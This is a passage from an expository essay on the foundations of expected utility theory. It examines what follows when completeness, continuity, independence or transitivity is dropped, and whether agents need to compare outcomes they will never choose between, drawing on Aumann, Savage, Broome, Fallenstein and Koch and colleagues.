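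No real-valued function can rank these lotteries, even one that isn't an expected value. For each chance x of saving the forest, there is a lottery that scores (x, 0) and a better one that scores (x, 1). The function would have to give the two lotteries different numbers, with an interval between them. The intervals for different values of x could not overlap, so each would contain a different fraction. But there are only countably many fractions and uncountably many values of x.

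Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that giving up continuity always leads to a hierarchy of this kind, and *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (Fishburn, 1971) gave a simpler derivation. *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1989) states the theorem for n outcomes: preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if there is an ordered list of utility functions u₁, …, u_K, with K at most n − 1, such that the agent ranks lotteries by comparing their lists of expected values in dictionary order.

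The proof applies the separation argument from the multi-utility theorem repeatedly, and the first application gives u₁. Without continuity, some differences p − q for which the agent strictly prefers p to q may lie in the separating boundary, where u₁ gives both lotteries the same value. Such differences form another convex cone in a space with fewer dimensions, and a second separation gives u₂. The process stops after at most n − 1 steps, because lists of n numbers that sum to zero form a space with only n − 1 dimensions.

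The preferences determine the functions lower down the list less fully than the first. In an example that Blume and colleagues take from the economist John Chipman, an investor first minimises the probability of ruin and then, among gambles with equal probabilities of ruin, maximises expected wealth. Blume and colleagues' second function assigns ruin a value of −1, but −1,000 would represent the same preferences, because the second function is used only to compare gambles with equal probabilities of ruin.

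### Can an agent neglect the ties?

Fallenstein (2012), in *Math appendix for "Why you must maximize expected utility"*, recovers a single utility function from these preferences. Call p much better than q if the agent strictly prefers every lottery close enough to p to every lottery close enough to q, where lotteries are close if their probabilities differ only slightly. Suppose there are finitely many outcomes and the preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence. Then there is an ordinary utility function u such that

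p is much better than q if and only if u(p) > u(q).

The relation "much better than" yields a complete ranking that satisfies continuity and independence. The function u is unique up to a change of scale and zero point, and it is constant only if the agent is indifferent between all lotteries.

For the agent that puts the forest first, u is u₁. The lottery that scores (0.501, 0) is much better than the one that scores (0.5, 1), because small enough changes to both still leave the forest safer in the first. A is better than D but not much better, because mixing even the smallest chance of B into A makes it worse than D. So u determines the agent's preference between any two lotteries unless they have exactly the same u. The agent's full preferences still rank many of these tied lotteries, so the ties are not gaps in its preferences.

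Fallenstein argues that an agent can ignore the ties in practice. The lotteries over n outcomes fill a space of n − 1 dimensions, while those with any particular expected utility fill a slice with fewer dimensions, like a line in a triangle. It would be a remarkable coincidence for two of the agent's finitely many options to fall in the same slice. If a limited agent does calculate a tie, Fallenstein recommends improving the calculation instead of using a lesser concern to break the tie.

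The argument from dimensions depends on options being scattered over the whole space, as if drawn at random, and the investor's options are not. Every gamble with no chance of ruin has the same value on the first function, so certain wealth of 10 ties exactly with certain wealth of 20. An investor that used only the first function would have no reason to take the 20. These gambles form a thin slice of all gambles, but most of the investor's ordinary decisions could be between them.

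A defender of Fallenstein's claim could answer that no real option has exactly zero chance of ruin, and that an agent that gives some probability to every hypothesis, however strange, will usually find a tiny difference in that chance between options. But then the investor will give up any amount of wealth to reduce the chance of ruin by one in a trillion, and its concern for wealth will hardly ever affect what it does. The advice to keep calculating has a similar consequence, because further calculation might always reveal some difference in the chance of ruin, and so the investor should continue until it runs out of time. If the estimates are still equal then, the investor can only use the second function to choose.

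So the claim is reasonable for an agent whose probabilities are fine enough to distinguish nearly all its options. Agents that use rounded estimates, or that treat the two sides of a coin as equally likely, will often face exact ties, and dropping the lower functions would ignore preferences they have in those cases.

### Utilities that are not real numbers

If the utility of B must be positive but smaller than every positive real number, we can use a number system that contains such a number. Let ε be such an infinitesimal. The combined function u₁ + εu₂ gives A, D, B and C the utilities 1 + ε, 1, ε and 0. A mixture of D and C with probability β of D has expected utility β, which is greater than ε for every positive real β. A single function therefore represents the agent's preferences, as in the standard theorem. *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger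 and Dekel, 1991) likewise shows that infinitesimals and lexicographic lists are equivalent in a related theory with a hierarchy of probability distributions.

Pedersen and Alexander (2025), in *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*, prove a general result of this kind. Their gambles pay an amount of utility, on a scale fixed in advance, that depends on the state of the world. An agent that finds f at least as good as g is willing to give up g for f. Its preferences are coherent if no finite package of such exchanges, in any positive amounts, has both of these features:

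- in every state, what the agent gives up is worth at least as much as what it receives;
- either the agent strictly prefers what it receives in one of the exchanges, or the total it gives up is definitely better by a chosen standard, such as being worth more in every state.

Suppose the agent's preferences are complete, and the available gambles include all constant payoffs and anything obtained by adding or rescaling gambles. The preferences are then coherent if and only if they rank gambles by an expected value in some ordered field (a number system with the usual arithmetic and a compatible order) that contains the real numbers. Pedersen and Alexander build their field from power series in ε and compare two series by the first term in which they differ.

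The theorem does not assume transitivity separately, but complete and coherent preferences always have it. If an agent prefers f to g, g to h and h to f, then exchanging g for f, h for g and f for h cancels out exactly, although the agent strictly prefers what it receives each time. Coherence rules this out. The theorem does assume completeness. Coherent preferences with gaps can always be extended to complete ones, but the extension adds preferences that the agent didn't have. Enlarging the number system therefore removes the need for continuity but not for completeness.

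In *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017) dropped both completeness and continuity. Preferences that satisfy transitivity and independence can still be represented by several lexicographic hierarchies, where one option is at least as good as another when every hierarchy ranks it at least as high. This holds even in infinitely many dimensions, where a set of ordinary utility functions can fail to represent the preferences.

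### Why gaps and continuity conflict

Given the other axioms, the usual forms of continuity are equivalent for complete preferences, but not for incomplete ones. *A Condition for the Completeness of Partial Preference Relations* (Schmeidler 1971) considers transitive preferences over any connected space, meaning one that does not split into two separate pieces. Suppose that, for every option, the set of options at least as good and the set of options at most as good are closed (they contain their boundaries), and the set of strictly better options and the set of strictly worse ones are open (they contain no boundary points). If the agent strictly prefers at least one option to another, its preferences must then be complete. Giarlotta and Watson (2020) later showed that the topology, which determines what counts as a boundary, is not independent of the preferences, and that it is enough for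 the topology generated by the preferences to be connected.

Dubra (2010; journal version 2011), in *Continuity and Completeness under Risk*, proved the corresponding theorem for lotteries over finitely many outcomes. Suppose preferences satisfy transitivity and independence, every lottery is at least as good as itself, and at least one strict preference exists. Then any two of the following conditions imply the third:

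- Mixture continuity, Herstein and Milnor's closed condition on the weights in a mixture.
- Open continuity (Dubra's Archimedean axiom): if p ≻ q, then for any r there is an α strictly between 0 and 1 such that αp + (1 − α)r ≻ q.
- Completeness.

Open continuity is stronger than the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom, which applies only when q ≻ r. In open continuity, r can be any lottery, including one that the agent can't compare with q. Dubra's proof shows that the two continuity conditions give the closed and open sets that Schmeidler's theorem needs.

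The agent with gaps from the previous section, whose two utility functions give B the values 0.4 and 0.7, illustrates the conflict. Its preferences satisfy mixture continuity. But the agent prefers L(0.7) to B, and no longer does once L(0.7) is mixed with even a tiny chance of C, because the result is a lottery L(α) with α just below 0.7. Since B is better than C, the example violates the ordinary von Neumann–Morgenstern continuity axiom as well as open continuity.

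Under Evren's rule, which requires a strictly higher score on every function, the agent no longer prefers L(0.7) to B. Its remaining strict preferences satisfy open continuity. But mixture continuity fails, because L(α) is better than B for every α above 0.7, while L(0.7) is not at least as good as B.

Making the agent indifferent at the boundary would not help. If L(0.7) were exactly as good as B, then L(0.6), which is worse than L(0.7), would also be worse than B, although the agent is supposed to have no preference between them. Complete preferences avoid the problem because they have indifference at the boundary and no gap beside it.

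McCarthy and Mikkola (2017), in *Continuity and completeness of strongly independent preorders*, extended the theorem to infinitely many dimensions and examined the weaker von Neumann–Morgenstern form of continuity. Together with mixture continuity, this weaker form divides the options into classes, and two options are comparable exactly when they are in the same class. If two options are incomparable, then no option can be at least as good as both, or at most as good as both. This excludes most realistic gaps, since an agent that can't rank saving the forest against saving the language can easily rank saving both above saving either.

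They regard the theorem as an impossibility result and think that the open and closed conditions are about equally plausible in the abstract. One response they consider is to treat the result as a new argument for completeness. The example makes that look like a large concession. The two rules disagree about L(0.7) and B but agree about L(α) and B for every α just above or below 0.7. Giving up one form of continuity settles this boundary case one way or the other, while accepting completeness to keep both forms would fill the whole gap from 0.4 to 0.7. Still, a defender of gaps cannot describe all continuity axioms as harmless technical assumptions, and has to say which form the agent satisfies.

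### Without independence

An agent might rank lotteries by the value of the worst outcome that has any chance of occurring. This gives every lottery a number, so the ranking is complete and transitive, but it violates independence. Suppose the outcomes A, B and C have values 1, 0.5 and 0. The agent prefers A to B, so independence requires it to prefer an even chance of A or C to an even chance of B or C. But it is indifferent between the two gambles, because the worst outcome of both is C.

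These numbers are not expected values under any utility function. Any utility function that puts A above C gives an even chance of A or C a higher expected value than C, whereas this agent treats a gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of C as no better than C for certain.

The worst-outcome rule also violates continuity, since no mixture of A and C is better than B unless the chance of C is zero. An agent that ranks lotteries by expected utility minus variance, a measure of how widely the utilities are spread, violates only independence. With the same three values, L(α) scores α − α(1 − α), which is α². The agent prefers B, at 0.5, to L(0.7), at 0.49. Mixing L(0.7) evenly with A gives L(0.85), which scores 0.7225. Mixing B evenly with A gives a lottery with expected utility 0.75 and variance 0.0625, which scores 0.6875. The agent now prefers the mixture with L(0.7) to the mixture with B,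 although both were mixed with A in the same proportion.

This second rule satisfies completeness, transitivity and every form of continuity described above. The economist Gérard Debreu proved that preferences over these lotteries have a continuous numerical ranking if they are complete, transitive and continuous in the closed sense. Independence makes the ranking an expected value. Without it, we can't calculate a lottery's value from the utilities of its outcomes unless we also know the agent's rule for combining them. Economists have developed many such rules, known as non-expected utility theories. Without independence, any transformation of the numbers that preserves the order of the lotteries also gives an equally good ranking, so differences between the numbers no longer have a fixed meaning.

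### Without transitivity

Hara, Ok and Riella (2015), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, kept independence and asked what the other axioms add to it. They showed that a collection of sets of utility functions can represent any preference that satisfies independence and ranks every lottery at least as good as itself. A lottery p is at least as good as q exactly when every set contains at least one function u with u(p) ≥ u(q). They picture each function as one of the agent's "selves" and each set as a coalition that can block this ranking if all its members strictly favour q.

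Their theorem on dropping transitivity alone covers compact sets of outcomes, which include all finite ones. Preferences satisfy completeness, independence and closed continuity if and only if they have such a representation in which any two sets share a function, and the sets and the collection of them satisfy technical conditions such as compactness. The shared function guarantees completeness. If p were not at least as good as q, every function in some set would give q the higher value. If q were also not at least as good as p, every function in another set would give p the higher value. A function in both sets would have to do both, which is impossible.

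Maurice's cycle, in which he prefers home to Rome, Rome to the mountains and the mountains to home, fits this theorem without any finer description of the outcomes. Take three utility functions with these values:

| | Home | Rome | Mountains |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| u | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| v | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| w | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The collection consists of the three pairs {u, v}, {v, w} and {u, w}. (The theorem also requires each set to contain the weighted averages of its members, but adding them doesn't change any comparison.) Maurice strictly prefers one lottery to another when at least two of the three functions give it a higher expected value. Two functions rank home above Rome, two rank Rome above the mountains, and two rank the mountains above home. His preferences satisfy completeness, independence and closed continuity, but each destination is worse than one of the others, so none is maximal.

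Weaker forms of transitivity restrict the collection further. Hara and colleagues show that if there are no cycles of strict preference, all the sets can share a single function. Whenever the agent strictly prefers p to q, this function gives p a higher expected value, as an Aumann utility does. With finitely many certain prizes, the prize it ranks highest is at least as good as every lottery over them. Other familiar results depend on full transitivity. For example, a risk-averse agent whose preferences aren't fully transitive may not prefer to spread its money over three or more assets.

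If strict preference is transitive but indifference need not be, one set of functions is enough to represent the preferences. The agent finds p at least as good as q when *some* function in the set gives p at least as high an expected value, whereas the multi-utility theorem requires *every* function to do so. With the two functions from the forest and language example, the *some* rule makes the agent indifferent between B and L(0.5) and between B and L(0.6), although it prefers L(0.6) to L(0.5). Its preferences are therefore complete but not transitive. With the same two functions, the *every* rule gives transitive but incomplete preferences, because the agent doesn't rank B against L(0.5) or L(0.6). The *some* rule also satisfies both mixture continuity and open continuity, which Dubra's theorem would rule out for transitive preferences with the same pattern.

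A similar choice arises when an agent has one utility function but several probability distributions. Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, compare agents that require every distribution to support a preference with agents that require only one. The first kind has transitive but generally incomplete preferences, and the second has complete but generally intransitive ones. Nakamura and Yanagita also study rules between these extremes. One rule, which averages two opposite ways of combining the distributions, satisfies completeness and a weaker form of transitivity that prevents inconsistent rankings of prospects whose value doesn't depend on the state of the world.

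### What each axiom contributes

The table assumes finitely many outcomes and keeps every axiom that a row does not drop, with continuity in its closed form.

| Axiom dropped | What remains | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A set of utility functions; one lottery is at least as good as another when every function gives it at least as high an expected value | A ranking of every pair; a utility function unique up to scale and starting point |
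| Continuity | An ordered list of utility functions, or one function whose values can include infinitesimals | A real-valued utility function; trade-offs between a higher concern and a lower one |
| Independence | A numerical ranking of lotteries | The link between the ranking and expected values; a fixed meaning for differences in utility |
| Transitivity | A collection of overlapping sets of utility functions; one lottery is at least as good as another when some function in each set gives it at least as high an expected value | A single ranking from best to worst; the guarantee of a maximal option in every finite set |

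## Comparisons between options nobody will ever choose between

An agent that drops completeness loses its single utility function, but this is a reason to rank every pair of options only if the missing comparisons matter. In a 1962 paper, Aumann gave several reasons to doubt that rationality requires them. Some decisions are too complex for intuition, and in other cases a person has only rough preferences. For example, someone may prefer cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, prefer the lottery if those chances are swapped, and be unwilling to say exactly where their preference changes. The axiom also covers highly hypothetical situations that the person will never face, and they may feel unable to reach an "honest" decision about them.

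People meet the first two difficulties in choices they have to make. The third concerns choices that never arise, so ranking the options seems to have no use.

A comparison can be easy even if nobody will ever face the choice. The online discussion *Why Universal Comparability of Utility?* opens with the question of how an agent could compare a world where the only food is peach ice cream with a world where Shakespeare never existed. One commenter would give up Shakespeare, because he was a single writer and the alternative is to lose almost all food. Ordinary attitudes to food and literature settle the comparison. So Aumann's remark challenges the demand to rank hypothetical options only where the agent's attitudes don't settle the ranking.

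### Constant acts

The standard theorems need hypothetical comparisons to measure utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method finds the utility of an outcome by comparing that outcome with lotteries between a better and a worse one, at every probability, whether or not anyone could arrange such lotteries. The statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 theory goes further, deriving both probabilities and utilities from preferences between acts, where an act is any assignment of consequences to states of the world.

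*Context-Dependent Utilities* presents Savage's own example. A cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. Breaking the sixth into the bowl gives a six-egg omelet if the egg is good, and no omelet and five wasted eggs if it is rotten. Because the theory counts any assignment of consequences to states as an act, it also contains an act that gives a six-egg omelet in both states. This is a constant act, one that gives the same consequence in every state. If the sixth egg is rotten, this act requires the cook to make a six-egg omelet from five good eggs and a rotten one.

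Savage used constant acts to compare consequences. He defined preferring one consequence to another as preferring the act that always gives the first to the act that always gives the second. The comparison also matters for measuring probability. If an agent would rather win a prize if it rains than if it is sunny, Savage inferred that the agent thinks rain more likely. This inference works only if the prize is worth the same in both states. Someone might prefer to win an umbrella if it rains, for example, even if they think rain very unlikely.

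An agent's beliefs and utilities can become confounded. If it cares a great deal about what its act does in some state, it may think the state likely, or it may attach high utility to the consequences there. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) cites the exchange between Aumann and Savage for this problem, and *Expected Utility in 3D* (Baccelli, 2021) lists the exchange among the early statements of it. Aumann's letter was published as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (Aumann, 1987).

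Constant acts are hard to combine with the idea that an outcome includes everything the agent cares about. If the agent cares about the weather, "a wet day at the beach" is an outcome, and no act can produce it in a state where the sun shines all day. Koch and colleagues describe a version of their own theory in which every consequence includes the state it occurs in. That version has no constant acts, so axioms about them have no effect. One can prove a version of Savage's theorem without constant acts, but only for a smaller set of acts.

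### Outcomes that include the option turned down

The philosopher John Broome found a similar conflict between detailed descriptions and practical choices. *Can a Humean be moderate?* (2009), a chapter first published in 1993, discusses the view, associated with David Hume, that no preference is irrational on its own. Moderate Humeans add that some combinations of preferences, such as cycles, are irrational. Broome argues that this moderate position is unstable.

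Maurice prefers home to Rome, Rome to the mountains, and the mountains to home. This cycle disappears if being at home counts as two different options, depending on which trip he turned down. His ranking, from best to worst, is then: home having turned down Rome, Rome, the mountains, home having turned down the mountains. By transitivity, he must prefer being at home having turned down Rome to being in the mountains. But nobody can offer him that choice, because if he stays at home when the mountains are available, he has turned down the mountains. Broome calls preferences like this non-practical.

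An agent could describe every outcome as including the option it turned down. Suppose it picks x over y, y over z, and z over x. The first choice is between "x, having turned down y" and "y, having turned down x", and the other two are between similar pairs. Transitivity applies only when two preferences share an outcome, and these three pairs contain six different outcomes. It can connect the three preferences only through non-practical preferences, so it places no restriction on the choices themselves.

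In a numerical example from Koch and colleagues, each of three lotteries pays one of three amounts with equal probability: a pays 2, 4 or 9, b pays 1, 6 or 8, and c pays 3, 5 or 7. The agent wants only to do better than the option it turned down. If the lotteries are independent, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each with probability 5/9, so the agent's choices between pairs form a cycle. Koch and colleagues reply that the preferences are transitive once the description of each option includes the rejected lottery. On that description, "a rather than b", "b rather than c" and "c rather than a" are equally good, and all are better than the three opposite choices. This answers the charge that the agent violates an axiom, but it does so in the way that worried Broome, by redescribing the options without changing the agent's three choices.

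Broome's remedy is to restrict how finely we may divide outcomes. We might count two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other, or we might hold that rationality sometimes requires indifference. He argues that a moderate Humean can accept neither rule, because each would make some individual preferences irrational.

The philosopher James Dreier suggested asking the agent about its non-practical preferences instead. If cowardice explains Maurice's choices, he should say that he would rather be at home having turned down Rome than be in the mountains. Someone else might make the same three choices because Rome makes her homesick whenever she could have stayed at home. She distinguishes two ways of being in Rome, so asking her about being at home wouldn't reveal her reason. The relevant comparisons therefore depend on the explanation the agent gives. Some non-practical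 preferences are useful for this purpose, but an agent can make the relevant comparisons without ranking every pair of outcomes.

Fallenstein has an example closer to ordinary life. Alice has decided to give Bob, a member of her team, the same large bonus as last year. Then someone in another division e-mails her to ask whom she would recommend for a new project. Bob would love the project and would suit it perfectly, but Alice cannot spare him. She doesn't recommend him, but gives him a larger bonus because she could have. Adding an option that she rejects has changed her choice between the two bonuses.

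The inconsistency disappears if the larger bonus after a missed opportunity counts as a different outcome from the larger bonus without one. Fallenstein allows this as long as the preference is about the world and not about who is acting in it. For example, Alice may want Bob to have a larger bonus whenever the company could have moved him and did not. If preferences could depend on who is acting, two agents with identical preferences could come into conflict. Fallenstein imagines two AI systems that both want the Earth to survive, only one of which controls the world's nuclear weapons. If their preferences depended on whether "I" could destroy the Earth, the systems would want different things.

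Even with the restriction, some comparisons do not correspond to a practical choice. Once Alice has read her e-mail, she cannot choose between a world where Bob gets a larger bonus after a missed opportunity and one where no e-mail came and he gets an ordinary bonus. But she can decide in advance what to do in each case.

### What choices between plans leave undetermined

Let w describe a possible world in every respect except what the agent's plan brings about in it. A plan f gives the result f(w) in w, and w and f(w) together determine the outcome. For now, suppose the probability P(w) of each world is the same whichever plan the agent adopts. The value of a plan is

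V(f) = Σ P(w)u(w, f(w)),

where the sum is over all worlds.

Now choose any number c(w) for each world and add it to every utility in that world. The value of f becomes

Σ P(w)[u(w, f(w)) + c(w)] = V(f) + Σ P(w)c(w).

The last term does not contain f, so it adds the same amount to every plan, including random mixtures of plans, and does not change their ranking.

Suppose Alice thinks the probability that the e-mail arrives is 0.2. If it arrives, a larger bonus for Bob has utility 8 and the same bonus as last year has utility 5. If it doesn't, the larger bonus has utility 6 and last year's bonus has utility 10. The table gives the value of each plan, first with these utilities and then with 100 added to both utilities in the world where the e-mail arrives.

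| If the e-mail arrives | If it doesn't | Original value | With 100 added |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Larger bonus | Same bonus | 9.6 | 29.6 |
| Same bonus | Same bonus | 9.0 | 29.0 |
| Larger bonus | Larger bonus | 6.4 | 26.4 |
| Same bonus | Larger bonus | 5.8 | 25.8 |

With the original utilities, the best result without the e-mail (10) is better than the best result with it (8). After the change, the best result with the e-mail is far better (108 against 10). Alice chooses the same plan under both sets of utilities, so we can't infer from her choice whether she would rather the e-mail came.

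Her preferences between plans show how she weighs an improvement in one world against an improvement in the other. She prefers the second plan to the third, which means that, after allowing for the probabilities, giving Bob the right bonus matters more to her in the world without the e-mail. But these preferences don't show which world is better to begin with.

If the probabilities are unknown, we can also replace P(w) with another positive probability Q(w) and multiply the utilities in each world by P(w)/Q(w). This leaves the value of every plan unchanged, because each product of probability and utility stays the same. If Alice instead gave the e-mail a probability of 0.5, her utilities would be 3.2 and 2 with the e-mail, and 9.6 and 16 without it. The first plan would still have a value of 0.5 × 3.2 + 0.5 × 16 = 9.6, and the other three would keep their values too.

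A theorem that Koch and colleagues take from a textbook by David Kreps shows that these are the only freedoms, apart from a change of overall scale. A utility function v with probabilities Q ranks all plans exactly as u does with P if and only if there are a positive number a and a number b(w) for each world such that, for every possible result x,

v(w, x)Q(w) = a·u(w, x)P(w) + b(w).

If Q equals P and every world has positive probability, this means v is au plus a separate constant for each world. In the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, all outcomes share one free additive constant.

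Every plan is a lottery over outcomes, but all plans give the e-mail the same total probability, 0.2. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms also cover lotteries that give it a probability of 0.9, or 1. An agent that ranks all plans but has no view about which world is better therefore has incomplete preferences over this larger set of lotteries. Its multi-utility representation consists of u and every function obtained by adding a separate constant to u in each world. These functions all rank two lotteries the same way only if both lotteries give each world the same total probability, so any other two lotteries are incomparable. Unlike most incomplete preferences, these satisfy both mixture continuity and the ordinary von Neumann–Morgenstern form of continuity, because no lottery is at least as good as two lotteries that differ in the probabilities they give the worlds.

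An agent that chooses one policy for all possible worlds never chooses between the worlds themselves, provided its choice does not affect which world is actual.

Savage's constant acts do not fix the constants, because comparing x in every world with y in every world is one more comparison between plans, and the constants cancel as before. His axioms do not fix the probabilities either. Baccelli explains that two of the axioms are supposed to make utility independent of the state, but they remain satisfied if all the utilities in a state are multiplied by a positive number, because their order does not change. Savage's theorem yields unique probabilities only if we assume that the utility scale is the same in every state, and no preference between acts could confirm that assumption. Baccelli notes that if no agent who satisfies Savage's axioms treats any state as impossible, one could even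 give them all the same probabilities and attribute all the differences between them to utility.

Choices don't always show which worlds an agent thinks possible, either. An agent that gives a world probability zero ignores what its plan does there. So does an agent that thinks the world likely but is indifferent between all the results a plan could have in it. Baccelli shows that no choice between acts distinguishes the two agents. Such choices still establish how an agent ranks results, and the differences between them, within any world that affects its choices. Baccelli observes that for most decision theorists, measuring utility means no more than this. The remaining question, how results in different worlds compare, resembles comparing two people's welfare, since we may know exactly how each person ranks their own possible lives and still not know which person is better off.

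### Plans that change the probabilities

The argument about constants depends on every plan leaving the probabilities unchanged. If the probability of w under plan f is P_f(w), adding c(w) to the utilities in each world changes the value of f by

Σ P_f(w)c(w),

which can differ from plan to plan.

Suppose Alice can telephone the other division and reduce the probability of the e-mail from 0.2 to 0.1. Her best plan for the bonuses has an expected utility of 9.6 without the call and 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.8 with it, so she calls. Adding 100 to the utilities in the e-mail world changes these values to 29.6 and 0.1 × 108 + 0.9 × 10 = 19.8, so she doesn't call. Her choice now shows which world she prefers. If plans can shift probability between any two worlds, adding constants to the utilities leaves every choice unchanged only if the constant is the same for every world.

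Economists speak of moral hazard when an agent can influence uncertain events. Baccelli gives the example of a manager whose decisions affect how likely the company is to make a large profit. He thinks the economist Jacques Drèze may have been the first to notice that such cases matter for this problem. In *Espérance morale avec risque moral*, Drèze values each act by its expected utility when the agent follows the best available strategy for influencing events. He therefore has to weaken an earlier theory's axiom that it makes no difference whether a random device selects an act before or after the agent learns the true state. The timing matters to someone with influence, because a manager who learns early that her pay will depend on profits can work harder to increase them.

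The telephone call lets us compare the two worlds only if we know how Alice feels about making it. Suppose she values the e-mail world 100 more than before, but also enjoys the call enough to add 10 to the value of any plan that includes it. The plan is then worth 29.6 without the call and 29.8 with it, so the advantage of calling is 0.2, as in the original case. Baccelli warns more generally that when both probability and utility depend on the act, the two effects can cancel and leave behaviour that looks like ordinary expected utility maximisation. We could separate them here by seeing whether Alice still prefers to call when the call cannot affect the e-mail, since she would do so only if she enjoyed calling.

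Some worlds differ in ways that no plan can affect. Two worlds might be alike except that a forest existed in one of them fifty million years ago. An agent living today cannot affect whether the forest existed, so its choices would not show whether it thinks the forest made the world better. A person could still be glad to learn that the forest existed. If preferences are judgements about what is better, that gladness is some evidence of a preference. But it doesn't follow that rationality requires everyone to have a preference between the two worlds.

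### Comparing policies in different populations

Koch and colleagues include more comparisons in the theory so that the constants have definite values. In their main example, a physician must choose between a standard treatment and an experimental drug. Some patients would survive with either treatment, some with neither, some only with the drug, and some only with the standard treatment. A counterfactual utility function depends on both what happened and what would have happened under the other treatment. A physician can use such a function to express the view that killing a patient with a drug is worse than failing to save a patient.

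The types of patient play the same role as the worlds in Alice's case. Suppose a patient who needs the drug has utility 1 if the physician gives it and 0 otherwise, while a patient who needs the standard treatment has utility 1 with that treatment and −1 with the drug. Death from the drug (−1) is then worse than death from failing to give the drug (0). Adding 5 to both utilities for the second type of patient makes them 6 and 4, which reverses this judgement but doesn't change the ranking of treatment policies in a given population. We can infer from that ranking that the physician puts twice as much weight on avoiding the harm as on achieving the rescue, but not that she thinks one death is worse than the other.

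Koch and colleagues require the decision-maker to rank combinations of a policy and a population. She must say, for example, whether one policy in a mostly healthy population is better than another policy in a population with many sick people. If her ranking satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, it determines a utility function that is unique up to a change of scale and zero point. The ranking must also cover policies that give each patient the right treatment for their type, even though physicians cannot know a patient's type, because they see only the result of the treatment they give.

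The wider domain distinguishes attitudes that produce the same preferences within any single population. Suppose a decision-maker judges outcomes only by how many of the two treatments would save each patient. This count does not depend on which treatment the patient receives, so in any given population she is indifferent between all policies, just like someone who cares about nothing. Now suppose that in two populations everyone receives the standard treatment and dies, but the drug would have saved everyone in the first and nobody in the second. She prefers the first population, while the person who cares about nothing is indifferent. Standard utility theory assumes that a decision-maker cares only about results that actually occur. Koch and colleagues can therefore state this assumption exactly, as an additional axiom that requires indifference between the two populations.

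They use the same domain to reconcile counterfactual utilities with the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices that apparently violates independence.

To show that rankings across populations can matter in practice, they imagine a budget large enough to introduce a policy in only one of two cities. The example is unconvincing if the decision-maker cares about both cities, because she is then choosing between the policy in the first with no change in the second, and the policy in the second with no change in the first. Both populations exist either way, so adding a constant to the utilities of any type of patient changes the value of both options by the same amount, and her choice doesn't help determine the constants. It would help only if she disregarded the people in the city without the policy. A better example would be a public-health measure that changed how many people would benefit from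 the drug, because it would change the probabilities of the types.

The axioms imply that the utility function is unique for someone who ranks every combination, but not that a physician needs such a ranking to choose a treatment policy. Koch and colleagues' own theorem for a single population shows that she does not need one.

### Could any comparison turn out to matter?

One reason to want a complete ranking anyway is that nobody knows in advance which choices will arise. A contributor to *Why Universal Comparability of Utility?* writes that "reality is allowed to throw pretty much anything at you", and that an agent should have an answer even if new physics presents it with unfamiliar options. Fallenstein similarly assumes that we can never rule out an agent facing a given choice, and uses this to apply independence to all lotteries. Another contributor replies that completeness matters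 only for situations that are likely to come up. He thinks an agent whose behaviour is disordered in other situations is at risk only if someone could push it into them and would gain from doing so.

Uncertainty about which choices will arise is a good reason for an agent to be able to act in unfamiliar situations. But it can do so without complete preferences, either by taking any maximal option or by forming a preference when the choice arises. If it waits, it may learn something in the meantime that helps it decide.

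Uncertainty about the future is no reason to have preferences about impossible choices. Maurice can be sure that he will never be offered a choice between going to the mountains and being at home without having turned down the mountains, because choosing home would mean turning them down. One contributor proposes to make preferences complete by imagining two buttons that bring about two states of the world, and asking which the agent would press. If the options are complete worlds, including their pasts, this test does not cover every pair, because pressing a button cannot bring about a world that never contained one.

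Fallenstein also considers an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power, which could work out what to do in every conceivable situation and write the answers in a table. Its only choice would be which table to use. Such a table is a plan, so if the choice of table doesn't affect the probabilities of the worlds, the constants cancel here too, and the reasoner can prepare for every situation without ranking the worlds in which it might arise.

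### Preferences that could be completed

The philosopher James Joyce defends a weaker requirement, coherent extendibility. An agent may have incomplete preferences, but there must be at least one way to complete them that satisfies the other axioms. The agent doesn't have to find or adopt this completion.

We can therefore use hypothetical comparisons to test whether preferences are consistent. Suppose an agent ranks A best, C worst, and B somewhere between. L(α) is again the lottery that gives A with probability α and C otherwise. The agent has only two further preferences: it prefers L(0.5) to B, and it prefers an even chance of B or C to L(0.3). Neither looks wrong by itself. But if A has utility 1 and C has utility 0, the first preference requires B's utility to be below 0.5 and the second requires it to be above 0.6, so no completion that satisfies the axioms contains both. We can also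 see the conflict by mixing L(0.5) evenly with C, which gives L(0.25). By independence, the agent must prefer L(0.25) to an even chance of B or C, and therefore to L(0.3), even though L(0.3) gives a higher probability of A. The agent may never face L(0.25), and need not have had any opinion about it before.

By Aumann's theorem, preferences that satisfy his axioms over a finite set of outcomes are always extendible. Requiring extendibility is a real constraint on an agent that has only a few preferences, which may not yet include the ones that independence and transitivity would add. The requirement is reasonable if the agent intends to fill the gaps in its preferences, because without extendibility it would have to give up a preference it now has to fill them all. An agent that expects some gaps to be permanent has less reason to care whether all of them could be filled.

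The way outcomes are described limits how strict the requirement can be. Maurice's preferences have no transitive completion if being at home counts as one outcome, but they have several if it counts as two. So anyone who wants to criticise his choices still needs one of Broome's restrictions, or some other reason to reject the finer description.

An agent whose preferences could be completed may not behave as if it had completed them. As *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* points out, an agent with a gap between two options may pick one on one occasion and the other on the next, which a strict preference either way would rule out.

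For plans with fixed probabilities, coherent extendibility doesn't help Alice compare worlds. If her preferences between plans satisfy the axioms, every choice of constants gives a completion of them. The world with the e-mail is better in some completions and worse in others, and she can satisfy Joyce's requirement without choosing among them.

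## Examples and experiments that test for gaps in preference

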